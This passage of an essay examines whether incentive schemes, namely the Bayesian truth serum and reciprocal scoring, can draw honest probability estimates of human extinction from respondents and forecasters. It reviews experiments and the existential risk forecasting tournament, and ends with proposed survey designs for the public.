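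The theory behind the serum doesn't explain it either. Someone whose coin lands on tails learns nothing about how other people's coins landed, so she has no reason to expect tails to be surprisingly common. The participants also didn't see the scores when they reported their tosses. They were probably responding to being told that an algorithm was checking their honesty.

The promise has also made people's answers about spending money more realistic. Weaver and Prelec asked people to vote on whether everyone in their group should donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. Support was 44% in real votes, 76% in hypothetical votes, and 47% in hypothetical votes with the serum (50% among people who had practiced with it). The experiment had only 114 participants in total. In a similar experiment, Barrage and Lee (*A penny for your thoughts*, 2010) found that the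 serum removed this bias only inconsistently. According to Lehmann, average support across their two causes was 40% in real votes, 81% in hypothetical votes, and 66% with the serum.

### Scores without the promise

Weaver and Prelec tested the scoring alone by telling 27 people nothing about honesty. These participants saw their earnings after each of 60 items and had to work out for themselves which answers paid. They claimed to recognize 19% of the invented items overall, but the share fell during the survey, and by the last quarter it was below that of an ordinary group from the previous experiment.

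People can therefore learn from the scores without being told that honesty pays, but the experiment was a limited test of the serum. The 27 participants didn't predict anyone's answers, and they were paid according to scores from the previous experiment, whose participants had been told that honesty pays. In effect, the 27 were learning a fixed answer key, and they usually lost money if they claimed to recognize unfamiliar things.

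Most surveys ask only one or two questions about extinction, so respondents would have little chance to learn this way. A longer series of questions about threats might not teach them honesty either, because if "yes" happened to score well on the first few, they could learn to answer "yes" to the rest.

Frank and colleagues compared the promise alone with the promise plus visible scores. About 3,000 people reported five rolls of a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Both versions made the reports more honest, but they were still far from what fair dice would produce. Showing the current score beside each option had no significant further effect on the reported rolls. In another experiment, people chose their own pay for a quiz on US state capitals. The visible scores changed those choices, but nobody knows which choices were honest.

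### Studies that found no benefit

Two preregistered studies cast doubt on the promise. Schoenegger and Verheyen asked 706 people in the UK about seven topics, including free will and whether torture is ever permissible. An earlier study had found that the serum changed answers to four of these questions. This time it made no significant difference to any of them, although one result narrowly missed significance.

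Schoenegger and Verheyen also had a group predict other people's answers without any bonus. This group's own answers differed significantly from the ordinary group's on one question. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that researchers who use the serum to ask about extinction should include such a group. Someone about to answer 60% might choose a lower number after considering what most people will say, even if she ignores the bonus.

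Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, gave 877 people ten statements on sensitive subjects, such as older workers and sexism. People in the serum groups agreed with the statements less than the ordinary group did, by about a third of a standard deviation. Neville and Williams had expected them to agree more, because they thought the serum would make people admit to more unpopular views. Paying some participants a bonus halfway through, to show that the researchers would keep their word, made no significant difference. The participants may have tried to look good to researchers who said they were checking the answers. But some of the statements may have been less unpopular than Neville and Williams assumed, so the lower agreement could also have been honest.

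These results may differ partly because people had different reasons to answer dishonestly. In Weaver and Prelec's experiments, the promise had its largest effects when people could earn money by lying. In *Incentives in surveys*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) found that the serum had no effect on ordinary answers in a large survey on health and well-being, but reduced the bias that appeared in the well-being answers when the researchers set one option as the default. If the serum had no effect on answers about extinction, the result would therefore be ambiguous, since respondents might already have been honest or might not have believed the promise.

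The serum's effect on political exaggeration is also uncertain. In the experiments by Frank and colleagues, everyone had the same financial reason to lie. They note that the serum may work differently when groups want to push answers in opposite directions, as Democrats and Republicans might on a divisive issue. If liberals exaggerate the danger of AI and conservatives play it down, the two sides may also expect different answers from the public, which would violate the common-prior assumption.

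### Honest answers about feelings

Even if the serum made everyone honest, it would not show whether their answers were beliefs or attitudes. Weaver and Prelec describe it as a method for questions about private matters, including tastes. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* lists artistic judgments among its applications, along with chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. The closest application to AI risk so far seems to be Lee's *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2023). It also concerns what people like or want, since it set out to use a variant of the serum to measure how much consumers value 12 AI services.

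The formula uses only people's answers and their predictions of how others will answer. If the invented survey had asked "Do you find AI sinister?" and produced the same shares and predictions, the scores would still have been +0.29 for yes and −0.13 for no, even though nobody had estimated a probability.

Someone who dreads AI might sincerely turn that feeling into an answer of 80%. She would probably expect other people who dread AI to give high answers too, and would expect more of them than a calmer person would. She should therefore expect high answers to be surprisingly common, which gives her a reason to keep her answer under the Bayesian truth serum.

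People can still make sincere errors under the serum, as some of the invented items in Weaver and Prelec's second experiment show. In the group with the serum and no payment for claims, 54% said they recognized "interjunction", a made-up grammatical term, and 43% recognized a third *Sister Act* film that doesn't exist. These shares were about the same without the serum. Weaver and Prelec think many people really believed these items existed because they resembled real ones. Paying for honesty may likewise fail to correct a person who mistakes her dread of extinction for an estimate of its probability.

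The serum could still change some sincere answers by making people think harder. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, people in the serum groups took 7 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds for the others. A respondent who takes more time might notice that her 80% was only a feeling and replace it with an estimate. But the formula doesn't encourage this, because an honest report of a feeling can earn as much as an honest estimate. As with payments for correct answers, researchers couldn't tell whether lower numbers came from less exaggeration or from harder thinking.

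Respondents' predictions about one another don't solve this problem. People who think extinction is likely should give higher estimates of how many others think so than people who think it unlikely. But people who would wear a "Repent" sign also give higher estimates of how many others would wear one than people who wouldn't, so the same gap appears when the question is about willingness rather than probability.

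The serum might be more useful alongside the time-horizon test, in which separate groups answer about different dates. Researchers could promise both groups a reward for honesty. If the promise worked and about as many people said yes for 2050 as for 2100, deliberate exaggeration would be unlikely to explain the match, though the answers could still be feelings or estimates. To check whether the promise worked, researchers could add a few invented AI companies to a list of real ones and see whether fewer people claimed to recognize the invented ones than in a group paid a flat fee.

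## Scoring forecasters on predicting one another

A simpler method than Bayesian truth serum is to pay forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed it for questions that nobody can settle in time, or ever, such as how many lives a policy would have saved.

The researcher divides forecasters into two teams that can't communicate. Each person gives a forecast *f*, and her prize shrinks with the squared distance between it and *m*, the median forecast of the other team:

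$$(f - m)^2$$

If she is unsure what *m* will be, her best answer is the average of the values she thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who sees a 70% chance that the other team's median will be 10% and a 30% chance that it will be 50% should answer 22%. The formula doesn't include the event itself, so she has a reason to report her own estimate only if she expects the other team to be aiming at the truth too.

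### Three ways to agree

Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a large prize if all three give the same answer and nothing otherwise.

Each answer is an equilibrium, because if the other two forecasters say 0, the third can only lower her score by saying 500 million, however good her model is. The organizer can't rule out the lazy answers either, because he doesn't know which answer careful work would produce.

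Karger and colleagues add assumptions that leave only the 500 million. They assume that Anna always does the work and that the prize is large enough to justify it. They also assume that Bob and Charlie know at least one of the three is like her, and that everyone expects careful forecasters to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work themselves.

One person like Anna is enough here because a single mismatch means nobody wins the prize. She has much less influence when the target is a median. If the other 11 people on a team of 12 answer 0, the median is 0 whatever she says, and the opposing team should answer 0 as well. Forecasters paid by their distance from a median therefore have a reason to work hard only if they expect most of the other team to do so.

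Karger and colleagues also give a more general model, in which forecasters care about being right as well as about the prize. Each one receives a clue about the true value θ, and the clue is more precise if she puts in more effort. If α is the weight she puts on the truth and π the weight she puts on matching the others, her best forecast is

$$f = \frac{\alpha \, E[\theta] + \pi \, E[\bar{f}\,]}{\alpha + \pi}$$

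where *E*[θ] is her estimate of the truth and *E*[*f̄*] is the average forecast she expects from everyone else. In the model, everyone's clues are independent and right on average. Her own clue is then her best guess at both quantities, so she reports what she believes.

A forecaster who thinks the others are biased will expect their average answer to differ from her own probability. If she puts the chance of extinction at 2% but expects the others to answer 26% on average, she should say 14% if she gives the truth and the prize equal weight, and 20% if the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth.

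For this reason Karger and colleagues recommend forecasters with strong track records, who have little reason to suspect one another of bias. They also recommend large teams whose members share what they find. Otherwise, a forecaster who has read an obscure article might ignore it because she doubts the other team has seen it. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. People who answer a survey alone can't share such information.

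### Two experiments

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would soon have answers. The 1,284 participants, recruited through Prolific, made ten forecasts for June 30, including the oil price, the temperature in New York, the number of earthquakes, and new COVID-19 cases in India. For each, they gave a middle estimate, which they thought the true value was equally likely to fall above or below, and four other points showing how uncertain they were.

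The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the first, the five people whose forecasts came closest to what happened would each win $100. In the second, the prizes would go to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, five people would win $100 by lottery. A separate group of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions and competed to predict the actual outcomes most accurately.

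The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, where zero is the control group's average and lower numbers are better:

| Group | Error of middle estimates | Error of all five points | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against events | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

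On the main measure, the error of the middle estimates, people who predicted superforecasters did as well as people who predicted events (*p* = 0.40), and both groups beat the control group. When Karger and colleagues included all five points, people who predicted superforecasters did slightly worse than people who predicted events (*p* = 0.03). But that measure adds up each point's squared distance from the outcome, so it favors people who give narrow ranges, whether or not their confidence is justified. People who predicted events typically gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions.

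The second group seem to have mostly reported what they themselves thought. Their median forecast for new COVID-19 cases in India was about 122,000, close to the control group's 117,000 and far from the superforecasters' 75,000. Karger and colleagues had also told them that superforecasters were known to be very accurate, and that the best way to win was therefore to be as accurate as possible. This advice could have improved the answers even if nobody thought about the scoring, as could the promise that usually accompanies Bayesian truth serum.

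Lehmann points out that the experiment didn't test the method as proposed, in which teams predict each other. Participants instead predicted a separate panel that they probably expected to be much more skilled than themselves. He considers this closer to *proxy scoring*, in which researchers score people against an estimate that stands in for the truth. People might be less honest if they had to predict a group no more skilled than their own.

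The second experiment used two teams, each with about a dozen forecasters who had excelled in earlier tournaments. In the summer of 2020, they estimated how 13 policies, such as a mask mandate, would change the number of US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But forecasters can agree and still be wrong. The teams' combined median forecast for deaths that year without a new policy was about 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000.

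Even these forecasters sometimes gave answers that differed from their beliefs. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterward, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven estimated that their answers differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. Some suspected the other team of bias, and some used their own team's median to predict the other team's, even if they thought it was inaccurate.

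### Good predictors and low estimates

In the 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what superforecasters and experts would say (Clancy 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). They could earn money for predicting each other well, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the exercise as mostly asking people with good track records for their honest impressions.

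The best predictors of other people's answers gave much lower estimates of extinction risk by 2100:

| | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern for every source of catastrophe it asked about. Clancy sees this as one reason to trust the low estimates, since people who can predict their opponents' answers plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best. He thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right rather than the experts.

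However, the pattern could also appear if people assume that others think somewhat as they do. Suppose that a group's median estimate is 1% and that everyone predicts a number halfway between this median and their own estimate. Someone whose estimate is 0.4% will predict 0.7%, an error of 0.3 percentage points, while someone whose estimate is 7% will predict 4%, an error of 3 points. The first person predicts better because her own estimate is closer to the group's median, and this would be true even if the actual risk were 7%.

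Karger and colleagues report in their paper on the tournament that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk, which fits this explanation. But the explanation doesn't fully account for the experts. Their median was 6%, so those who gave about 6% should have been best at predicting fellow experts, yet the best predictors overall gave 1.1%, probably because they also had to predict superforecasters, whose median was 1%.

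Diligence may also have played a part, since a participant who skimmed the discussions might guess badly about other people and type a high round number for extinction. That would justify discounting some of the highest answers, but it wouldn't show that 0.4% is closer to the truth than 3%. A person can also know what others think without knowing whether they are right, as a pollster can predict a referendum without knowing what the new law will do.

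If people with low estimates had better judgment in general, they should also have been more accurate on questions that have since resolved, but the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no such relationship. Clancy also cited the limited evidence then available that generalists forecast at least as well as specialists. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later reported that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the resolved questions.

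### Paying the public to predict itself

Suppose a pollster splits a national sample in half and asks everyone for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Each person is paid $10, minus one cent times the square of the difference, in percentage points, between their answer and the other half's median. A woman who believes the chance is 2% expects most people to be alarmed and to say about 15%. If she is right about them, she loses $1.69 by answering honestly and nothing by answering 15%.

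Her payment therefore encourages her to report what she thinks the public will say. If everyone expects a round number such as 10%, everyone should answer 10%, and the result will match their expectation. A well-publicized poll could have the same effect. If newspapers reported a median of 15%, people who privately believed anything from zero to 60% could all earn the full $10 by answering 15%.

Karger and colleagues trace their method partly to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose, so a sensible contestant ignores her own taste. The hope is that elite forecasters will look for the truth because they expect each other to do so. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues stress that the method is meant for carefully selected, highly accurate forecasters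 and works only if each team assumes that the other is seeking the right answer. Members of the public have little reason to assume this about thousands of strangers.

The pollster could instead pay people for correctly predicting the answers of a panel of superforecasters, as in the 2021 experiment. This method worked for oil prices, probably because participants expected superforecasters to know more than they did. But someone who believes extinction has a 20% chance may think superforecasters are complacent and will say 1%. She would earn most by answering 1%, so the pollster would learn what she thinks of superforecasters rather than how likely she thinks extinction is.

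Close agreement between the two halves wouldn't show that the public has beliefs about extinction, either. If people in both halves express the same dread as similar numbers, the medians will match. The two halves would probably also match within each question format, even if the formats produced medians as far apart as the 5% and 1 in 15 million in the tournament's public survey.

### Asking for two numbers

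Guesses about public opinion can still be useful if a survey collects them separately. The tournament collected similar guesses from its participants, a practice Karger and colleagues call *shadowing*. For every question that will take decades to resolve, forecasters also predict the other team's median, and they soon learn how accurate they were.

In a version for the public, researchers could first ask, "What do you think is the percent chance that humans will go extinct by 2100?" They could then ask people to predict the median answer in the survey, explaining that half the answers will be higher and half lower. Researchers should pay only for the second answer, which they could check as soon as the survey ended, because paying people to match others on the first question would pull that answer toward the second.

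Here are some answers that people might give:

| Own estimate | Expected median | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | She thinks most people are more alarmed than she is |
| 80% | 5% | She is unusually pessimistic, or she is exaggerating to wake up a public she considers complacent |
| 15% | 15% | She judges others by herself, or she based her own answer on what seemed normal |
| 50% | 50% | She has no idea about either |

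A gap between the two numbers suggests that a respondent distinguishes her own view from the one she thinks is usual. The woman who answers 2% and 30% is probably not just giving the answer she thinks people are supposed to give. But the gap doesn't show that her own answer is a belief, since both numbers could express feelings.

A gap between the sample's median answer and the median people expect is also informative. Suppose the median answer is 10%, but people typically expect it to be 30%. They may have overestimated public alarm because they have read many frightening headlines, or some may have understated their own fears to avoid sounding silly while attributing those fears to everyone else. If people expect a median well below the actual one, they may have underestimated how worried others are, or many may have exaggerated their own answers while expecting everyone else to be honest.

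To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask a randomly chosen half of the sample to make their own estimates as accurate as possible. If that request lowered people's own answers but left their predictions of the median unchanged, exaggeration or careless thinking would be a more likely cause of the gap than a mistaken view of the public. Some people should also answer only one of the two questions, because thinking about the public's answer may change a person's own.

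The survey would be especially useful if one group gave both numbers as percentages and another gave both as "1 in X" odds. Suppose people in the first group typically say 5% and expect a median of 10%, while those in the second say 1 in 10 million and expect 1 in 5 million. The probabilities would differ enormously between the groups, but in both the typical person would put the risk at half of what she expects others to say. That would suggest that people have a fairly stable sense of how worried they are compared with everyone else, and that the response format determines the number they give.
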